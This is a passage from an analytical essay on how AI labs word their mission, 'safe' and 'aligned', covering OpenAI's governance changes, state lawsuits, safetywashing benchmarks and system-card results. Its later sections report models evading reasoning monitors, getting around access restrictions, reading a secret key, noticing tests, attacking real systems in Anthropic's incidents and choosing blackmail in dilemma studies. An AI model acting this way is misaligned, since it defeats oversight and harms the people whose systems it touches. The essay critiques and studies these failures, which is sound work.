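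OpenAI also kept safety in its other texts. Straight after the mission, the Charter says OpenAI will attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Even the 2024 return says, further down, that OpenAI set up a safety committee because of the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". Although this press release is not a binding definition, it shows that one of the officials who supervise OpenAI considers safety part of the mission. The deletion of "safely" is therefore weaker evidence of a change in priorities than Ebrahim suggests.

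The reply does not cover the other deletions. The Charter has no equivalent of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It says that OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and will try to limit conflicts of interest, which is a more modest promise. It calls for benefits to be "broadly distributed" but not evenly distributed. The new sentence also changes "humanity" to "all of humanity", which makes the set of beneficiaries sound larger, but it covers only AGI. The older tax returns were about general-purpose AI, which arguably includes the models people use today.

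OpenAI also made an earlier cut, in its return for 2023. In the 2022 return, it had said its affiliated companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and to do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". In 2023 it kept only the statement that they are legally bound to pursue the mission. The deleted words described the companies' duties, so removing them arguably matters more than removing a single adverb.

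Ebrahim's claim that the nonprofit's board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control is weaker. He bases it on the foundation's 26% stake in the company, but ownership and control are separate here. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* adds that the foundation's right to remove them is not exclusive.

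The smaller stake matters more for the sharing of profits. Before the restructuring, OpenAI capped investors' returns, and anything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit, which could have received most of the money if AGI had produced enormous profits. The caps are gone, and the foundation now has shares worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). The public may do better under this arrangement if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but much worse if it becomes as dominant as its founders feared an AGI company could be.

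### The Charter and "Our principles"

The mission sentence appears in both the 2018 Charter and the principles Altman published on 26 April 2026, but the promises around it have changed considerably.

Altman's text omits several of the Charter's firmest statements. It leaves out that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", where a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first. It also leaves out the promises to help a rival that comes close to AGI and to act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. The last omission is awkward because, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. However, the California agreement separately requires conflict-of-interest policies.

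Altman also added that the most important decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, and not only by AI labs. He promises users wide freedom in how they use OpenAI's products, and says OpenAI will spend foundation money on defences against new risks, such as AI that makes it easier to create a pathogen. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could mean a pause, though he does not say who would decide that one was necessary.

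Under "universal prosperity", Altman says OpenAI buys huge amounts of compute and builds data centres around the world because it believes in prosperity for all. He may be sincere, but if expansion itself counts as progress towards the mission, almost any growth in OpenAI's business would serve it, and the mission would rule out very little.

The verbs in Altman's longer text are also weaker than the Charter's. The word "commit" or "committed" occurs five times in the Charter, each time with something for OpenAI to do, such as carrying out "the research required to make AGI safe". It occurs once in Altman's text, in the closing lines, where OpenAI is "committed to doing our part to make the future better than the past". Elsewhere he mostly writes that OpenAI believes, wants, needs or expects something, and no one could show that the company had broken statements like these. In Altman's defence,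 the Charter also has soft verbs, including "attempt" and "strive", and it may be more honest to state a hope than to guarantee a result that depends on governments and competitors.

The newer text is stricter than the Charter in one respect. Altman promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and the Charter contains no such promise. An outsider could check whether OpenAI keeps it by comparing versions and looking for an announcement with reasons. As an example of a possible change, Altman describes OpenAI giving users less freedom for a time in order to make society more resilient.

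He does not mention the Charter, though, so all of its promises are as uncertain as the one to help a rival. If the new principles replace the Charter, OpenAI has already changed its principles without giving the explanation it promises in the new text.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI has less freedom to drop the Charter than Altman's silence might suggest. The California agreement requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice goes further and says the company will use those principles. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity".

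The California agreement gives the mission practical effect mainly through rules about decisions:

- The company must have the same mission as the foundation.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
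- The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission".
- The foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission.

Outsiders can easily check some of these terms, such as whether a report has appeared. But none of them defines a benefit, and the strongest rule covers only safety and security. On other questions, such as what to charge for a model in a poor country, the directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue, so the rule's scope is also unclear.

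A year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who supervise the company are supervising themselves. The agreement required a second director, in addition to the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The agreement refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but even these critics accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

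The critics' other main charge is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and then dismantled safety teams. The claim about the mission repeats Ebrahim's complaint and has the same weakness. The critics are right that the foundation must put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, since its directors have a duty to the mission. But for the company, the agreement expressly rules out financial considerations only on safety and security issues.

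There is some evidence that the mission has affected decisions. Kolter testified in court in 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others many more times. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why. The group also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone specifically to help it supervise the company.

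OpenAI's first annual report fell due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for it to cover, including the safety committee's powers and resources, the directors' divided loyalties and the effect of a stock market flotation. All eight concern how OpenAI governs itself, so the company could cover them in full without showing whether people in general were better off. It is much harder to measure who gains from AI than to find out who sits on a board, so the critics had good reason to ask about governance. But this means that even OpenAI's closest observers have not yet proposed a way to tell whether the mission is succeeding.

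### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, made the most expensive attempt to enforce the mission. He claimed that by becoming a profit-making business, OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated money for the charitable purpose the donor gave it for. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the foundation as much as $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026), and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

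On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors decided only that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided what OpenAI's founding promises meant or whether the company had broken them, so the verdict is not evidence that OpenAI kept them.

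A lawyer for the OpenAI defendants told the jury that Musk had donated without conditions and so had no charitable trust to enforce. On that view, the founding statements may have inspired Musk's donations, but they gave him no rights. OpenAI was disputing one donor's rights and was not denying that it had a mission, although its argument resembles a retreat to a narrow reading under challenge.

The dispute over timing also shows how vague promises complicate a lawsuit. Musk had three years to sue from the point when he knew, or should have known, of the breach. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its limits on profits. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI stressed that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and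 that the for-profit company dated from 2019. A promise to benefit humanity without regard to profit has no obvious point at which it is broken, so a donor may have too little proof to sue at the first worrying sign and run out of time while waiting for more.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's stated corporate purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This is less ambitious than OpenAI's mission because it omits the word "all" and does not commit Anthropic to ensuring any outcome. Critics can judge Anthropic against it before AGI exists, however, because "advanced AI" includes the models the company sells today and "responsible" describes how it behaves. But "long-term" lets Anthropic answer almost any complaint about present harm by saying the benefits may come later.

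The two companies also answer to different people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business with a declared public purpose, and no charity controls it. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that purpose, but gives the public no similar right. The wording of OpenAI's commitment is no easier to test than Anthropic's, but attorneys general can demand information about that commitment on the public's behalf.

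Google took a different approach in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In its AI Principles, the company said that AI should be socially beneficial and listed applications it would not pursue: weapons, technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

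In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and dropped the list. The new text still refers to international law and human rights, but its main test is whether a project's likely overall benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. Google's executives pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development, a view a company can reasonably hold. Anyone could see the change by comparing the two texts, so this was an open withdrawal of a commitment rather than a case of dual-reading language.

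The old list also had loose terms, especially "overall harm", but a journalist could ask whether Google was building a weapon and expect a yes or no. The ban on weapons also protected the people a weapon might injure, no matter how much the project benefited others. Under the new test, Google itself can weigh those injuries against the benefits to everyone else.

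## What labs mean by "safe"

"Safe" seems to leave a lab less room for interpretation than "beneficial". A company can call a product beneficial if it injures a few people and helps many more, but few parents would call that product safe. Yet AI labs use "safe" in at least four senses, and evidence that a system is safe in one sense may show nothing about whether it is safe in the others.

### Four senses

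OpenAI has used all four in its own texts.

- No catastrophe: the model will not help cause a disaster on a very large scale. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that its models so far had been "safe to deploy" in the areas it tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.
- No harm to ordinary users: people can use the product without getting hurt. OpenAI's safety page, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, speaks of making life better for everyone, "which means making it safe for everyone".
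- Outputs that follow the content policy: the model refuses what the company's rules forbid and answers the rest. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company reported progress in "safely completing unsafe requests" without refusing harmless ones.
- Risk judged acceptable by the company: some danger remains, and the company has decided to accept it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal group that advises the company's leaders on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

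A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon can still give a patient lethal medical advice. A chatbot can fully follow its content policy and still hurt someone, if the policy permits months of sympathetic conversation that deepen a delusion. It can also break the policy without hurting anyone, such as by refusing to help with a chemistry lesson.

OpenAI's general definition of safety, given on its website, is "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This does not settle which sense applies, because it describes an activity, and a company can work hard at that activity and still sell something dangerous. The definition may suit a research department, but a parent could not use it to decide whether a child should have an account.

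### What "safe to deploy" covers

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first tests whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in one of the three tracked areas. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The internal advisory group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently", so the final judgement is that the company considers the remaining risk of a catastrophe acceptable, which combines two of the senses above.

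A model can also pass because it is incapable of causing severe harm. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence, because even without safeguards they could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology. This is a good reason to believe that a model won't help start an epidemic, but it has no bearing on how the model talks to a lonely fifteen-year-old.

OpenAI put the qualification about tracked areas in the same sentence as "safe to deploy", so the framework would not mislead a careful reader. But a journalist who writes that a model "passed its safety tests", or a salesman who tells a school the same, drops that qualification and presents a finding about weapons and hacking as an assurance that the model is safe for children.

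The launch of Astra shows how many things one company can mean by the word in a single week. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it now believed those protections were sufficient for release. Its evidence was specific:

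- On a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.
- In a simulation, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

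OpenAI released the model two days later with a list of the seven "most important things to know" about the launch's safety. Six concern hacking, jailbreaks, misbehaving models, how such models are monitored, and conduct in browsers and offices. The seventh covers how Astra handles sensitive conversations, and one sentence in it says that Astra applies "age-appropriate safety boundaries more consistently" for users under 18. Many of these claims compare Astra with Sol, and a model can be safer than Sol without being safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model gave harmful advice in two of every 1,000 conversations with users in distress and the newer one in one. The newer model would be twice as safe on that measure, but if a million such conversations took place each week, it would still give harmful advice in 1,000 of them.

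To its credit, OpenAI also listed unfavorable results. Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and when testers told it to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was therefore more obedient than Sol, more dangerous if misused, and harder to monitor. Whether it was "safer" depends on which of these the speaker means.

### Safetywashing

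Researchers had already found a similar problem in the tests behind such comparisons. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measured a model's general capability. If they did, a lab could raise its "safety" score by making its model bigger and report the increase as progress on safety.

The researchers collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the single scale along which a set of scores varies most. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that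 one is the reverse of the other.

Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. The correlation was about the same for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A lab could therefore improve on either test without doing anything aimed at safety. Resistance to jailbreaks and some tests of social bias had a much weaker link with capability. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more hazardous. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should pursue goals that researchers can measurably separate from general improvement.

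The models in that study are long out of date, but later work strengthened its point about truthfulness. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built the MASK benchmark to separate honesty from accuracy. They asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else and compared the answers. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a high score for truthfulness had partly reflected knowing more facts.

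One fair objection to the term "safetywashing" is that capability gains can make ordinary users safer. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, its users benefit whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger computer. The objection fails for catastrophes, because the same gains can make a model more useful to someone planning an attack. A correlation between safety and capability is therefore good for ordinary users but possibly bad for catastrophic risk, and a lab that reports only an overall "safety score" conceals this difference.

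### How much harm counts

Two texts about catastrophes may set very different thresholds for what counts as one. OpenAI uses one definition in its Preparedness Framework and another in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The second definition takes its numbers from California's SB 53.

| | Preparedness Framework | California's SB 53 | Frontier Governance Framework |
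|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | More than $1 billion of damage to property | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
| From a single incident? | Not required | Required | Required for these figures |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's voluntary threshold is about 40 times the legal one for people and 200 times for money. The company's text for the law also mentions only deaths, while the statute counts serious injuries too. That may matter little in practice, since OpenAI introduces its figures with "including" and so doesn't present them as a complete list.

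In a hypothetical accident, a model escapes from a test environment and, with nobody directing it, shuts down the computers of a regional hospital network. Two hundred patients die, another 600 suffer serious injuries, and property damage comes to $3 billion.

Under SB 53 this is a catastrophe. It is a single incident, a cyberattack without human supervision. It killed or seriously injured 800 people, when the threshold is 50, and caused $3 billion in damage, three times the threshold. It also exceeds both figures in OpenAI's legal text. It is not "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework, because 800 people is short of the thousands required and $3 billion is at most 1.5% of the required damage. OpenAI could have thought an accident of this size fairly likely and still have correctly judged the risk of severe harm very low and called the model safe to deploy in that sense.

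The definition matters less at the start of the process than this suggests. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the High level for hacking by looking at what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model able to cripple a hospital network would probably qualify and so need safeguards. The definition matters more at the end, when OpenAI's leaders decide whether those safeguards are good enough, because the risk they have to minimise is the risk of severe harm.

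Some large harms also fall outside the lower thresholds. Suppose criminals used a model to carry out 1,000 separate attacks, each causing $300 million of damage. The $300 billion total would reach the level in the Preparedness Framework, but no single incident would reach California's $1 billion threshold.

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other protections cover many lesser harms. This division is sensible, since a team that has to think about pandemics may do it badly if it also handles every complaint about bad advice. But it makes "severe" a technical term that most people would misunderstand, because 200 deaths are severe by any ordinary standard. The figures may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August that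 the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

### The lawsuits of 2026

None of these definitions covers the death of one teenager, which is the kind of harm that brought the word "safe" into court.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has a section headed "Defendants Market ChatGPT as Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe", which quotes OpenAI's definition of safety and a LinkedIn post about keeping teenagers safe by default. The complaint contrasts these statements with several deaths. It alleges that Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged him, and that Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine two drugs. Florida also alleges that the free version does not check users' ages and that parental controls work only if a family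 chooses to link its accounts. The state brought ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Most of the remedies they seek concern users, such as stronger protections and civil penalties. Some of the suits also ask the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, so those suits address both consumer harm and catastrophic risk.

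The most direct charge came from Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who said, among other accusations, that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that "no system can be perfect" and that it would keep adding safeguards. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and tighter limits on the model's behaviour.

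Bird and OpenAI use "safe" in different senses. She means that a child can use the product without coming to harm. OpenAI's reply is about reducing risk, which leaves some in place. Altman had been blunter earlier that month. In an interview quoted in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), he said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird replied that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Altman's position is respectable, and societies take the same view of cars and swimming pools. But it is hard to reconcile with "safe for everyone", and the people who bear the risk had no part in the decision to accept it.

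The suits only partly meet the four tests for dual-reading language. The readings clearly differ, and OpenAI addressed parents in terms that invite the broad one. Clearer wording was also available, since the company had already limited its claim to certain areas in the Preparedness Framework. The evidence that OpenAI retreated under challenge is weaker. It defended its protections for young users, which addresses the states' complaint directly, rather than telling them that "safe" had only ever referred to weapons and cyberattacks. However, "no system can be perfect" is a smaller claim than the one on its safety page.

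Florida's case about the word "safe" is also weaker than its headline suggests. Much of the advertising in the complaint is about what ChatGPT can do, such as helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or a family tamale business, and not about safety. Some of the research it cites concerns AI chatbots in general. But the state does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone to win under its consumer protection law. Florida's courts ask whether a statement was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, so what matters most is how an ordinary reader would understand it. OpenAI could answer that general assurances about safety are puffery, but that argument would be awkward for a company that wants the public to take its safety promises seriously.

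In a suit filed on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. While the states complain that a company said too little about danger, the nonprofits use companies' warnings as evidence against them. If this argument succeeds, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving such warnings, and the public will learn less about the risks.

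### The case for several meanings

There are good reasons not to hold every lab to a single meaning of "safe". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI safety for everyone*, reviewed the research literature and found a wide range of practical safety work, much of it continuous with older engineering concerns such as reliability and robustness. They argue that equating AI safety with threats to human existence excludes researchers who work on other problems, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt those threats resist safety measures in general. Limiting "safe" to the absence of harm to users would be no better, because a lab could then truthfully apply the word to a friendly chatbot that gave expert help with a pathogen.

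Other industries can use "safe" in several senses because they tie each one to something specific. A doctor calls a medicine safe for adults at a certain dose, and a car's crash rating does not cover its brakes. Aviation and nuclear engineers go further and write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that nobody should continue a frontier training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

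A lab can say which sense of "safe" it means without writing a full safety case. It could write that it has tested whether a model helps with biological weapons and cyberattacks, that it considers the remaining risk of thousands of deaths low, and that it has not measured how months of daily use affect a fifteen-year-old. This is less reassuring than "safe", but a parent, a regulator and a security researcher would each know which part concerned them.

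## What labs mean by "aligned"

Labs and researchers use "aligned" to mean at least four different things. A judge who took up some states' request to restrict OpenAI's self-improving models would have to decide what counts as proof that a model is aligned, and the answer would depend on which meaning the judge chose.

### Four senses

- Intent: the model tries to do what its operator wants. Paul Christiano, the researcher who joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September, calls this intent alignment. In an interview with AXRP (2021) he defined it as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do".
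- Specification: the model follows its developer's written rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which set out how each company wants its models to behave.
- Test scores: the model behaves well when testers tempt it to lie, cheat or exceed its instructions.
- Lasting values: the model cares about the right things and continues to do so in situations nobody trained or tested it for. Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research funding, comes close to this sense when he describes alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests".

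Intent alignment concerns a model's motive, so an aligned model can make mistakes. A model that books a flight to the wrong Portland is still aligned if it honestly misread the request. Intent alignment is also relative to a person, so a model can be aligned with a fraudster.

OpenAI's Charter uses the word in yet another way, applying "value-aligned" to an organisation in its promise to help a rival. A lab's aims, whether admirable or terrible, don't determine whether the model it trains will obey or deceive it.

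A model can be aligned in one of the four senses and fail in another:

| Aligned in this sense | Not in this one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Specification | It writes a fraudster's letters because the fraudster asked |
| Intent | Test scores | It sincerely tries to tidy a disk and deletes the wrong folder |
| Specification | Intent | It refuses a nurse's legitimate question because a rule is too broad |
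| Test scores | Lasting values | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Lasting values | Intent | It reports its owner's tax fraud after the owner told it to keep quiet |

A model that followed its specification in every situation would get full marks from testers who graded it by that specification. But full marks would not prove that the model always follows its specification, because testers can try only a small sample of situations.

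### "The world's most intelligent and aligned model"

OpenAI used these words to introduce GPT-6 Astra in the first sentence of its launch post. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, makes the much smaller claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor.

The launch post lists results for six alignment tests, only one of which includes another company's models. That test gives models computer tasks designed to provoke mistakes, such as exposing confidential information or deleting data, and measures how often something unintended happens. Astra's rate was 2.4%, against 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0% for Sol. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has no score on any of the six. OpenAI ran the models on the same generic software to make the comparison fair, but it also designed the test.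 The claim to lead the world is therefore based on one OpenAI test that includes three models from one competitor. Further down, the post states the result more accurately, as fewer misaligned outcomes than the other leading models OpenAI tested.

About a week later, in a post for business customers, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model yet, with stronger adherence to human intent and authorization". That describes intent alignment, but the evidence is a test score. OpenAI said there that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol. This figure is for the models without their usual protections. With automated review of risky actions, the rates in the launch post are 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol, a 58% reduction.

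Other labs make similar claims. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called the model its most robustly aligned so far and said it suspected that no other developer had a better-aligned one. That month, Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model, rather than its most aligned, citing less flattery of users and more resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents. "Aligned" can also appear without a comparison, as in a November 2026 product post about "advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents" in the news list on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

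The public is likely to read "aligned" broadly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained misalignment as "when AI goes against intended goals", which suggests something about the model's character rather than its test scores. OpenAI's slogan therefore meets the first two tests for dual-reading language. It also meets the fourth, since OpenAI could easily have written "fewest unintended outcomes of the five models we tested" instead. It is doubtful that the slogan meets the third, because OpenAI published the narrower claim on the same day and did not retreat to it under pressure. However, OpenAI put the broad claim where far more people would read it.

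### Better aligned, but aligned enough?

Like "safer", "better aligned" is only a comparison. In one of the system card's tests, a model doing office work runs into a restriction, such as a message denying it access. The right response is to respect it. Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra is far better, and it still tried to get around a restriction almost one time in five. (The stakes in this test were mostly low, and OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards.)

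OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation and had an automated monitor flag bad behaviour. The monitor flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. Whether 34 such actions are few enough depends on what the model has access to and how much harm its users will tolerate.

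Good results are also harder to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested. In the simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI warns that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, its good behaviour "may not be reflective of true alignment". When the company excluded every task in which either model had written that it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence of improvement, but the check can't detect test awareness that is missing from the written reasoning, and Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes.

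The news site Transformer acknowledged that OpenAI's extensive tests suggest Astra is better aligned than earlier models. It also quoted OpenAI's admission that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to explain how its tests related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI was more honest in the revised card than companies are in most product literature, but it put no such caveat beside the slogan on the launch post.

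### When Anthropic called its own models misaligned

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models online. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. If so, the models could still have been aligned in the first sense, since they were trying to do what the prompt asked and mistook real systems for simulated ones. TechSpot reported that the company also conceded its models were not "perfectly aligned", which was a small concession because nobody had suggested that any model was.

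In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and withdrew the earlier explanation. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence the models saw. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, the model generally carried on, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it was reckless about the harm it might do. The company called this behaviour misaligned.

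It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Whether Mythos 5 was aligned therefore depends heavily on what "aligned" means. The model pursued the literal task with great persistence, but Anthropic, the operator, plainly did not want it to attack strangers, so it failed on any sensible reading of Anthropic's wishes. A model with lasting values would also have stopped much sooner. Tests before release had not revealed the problem, and Anthropic wrote that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

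The company replaced its first account with a less favourable one and published the evidence against the first. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. The mistake in the set-up cannot explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

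Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did similar things about 30% of the time. As Anthropic acknowledges, it is uncertain how far these rates apply outside a simulation.

### How far alignment training carries over

The fourth sense requires good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters whether training in one setting improves a model's behaviour in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases, and the researchers then tried several kinds of training:

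- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.
- Conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave good advice worked as well as that larger set, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

The advice conversations are the most encouraging result because they look nothing like the test. What the model learned from discussing people's problems with them changed how it acted when it had a problem of its own.

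Training on close copies of the test lowered the rate of bad behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did in situations far from its training, so it looked more aligned by its test score than by its behaviour elsewhere.

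In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models trained on such documents gave different answers when the researchers asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5. A model may therefore learn its specification well without fully adopting it.

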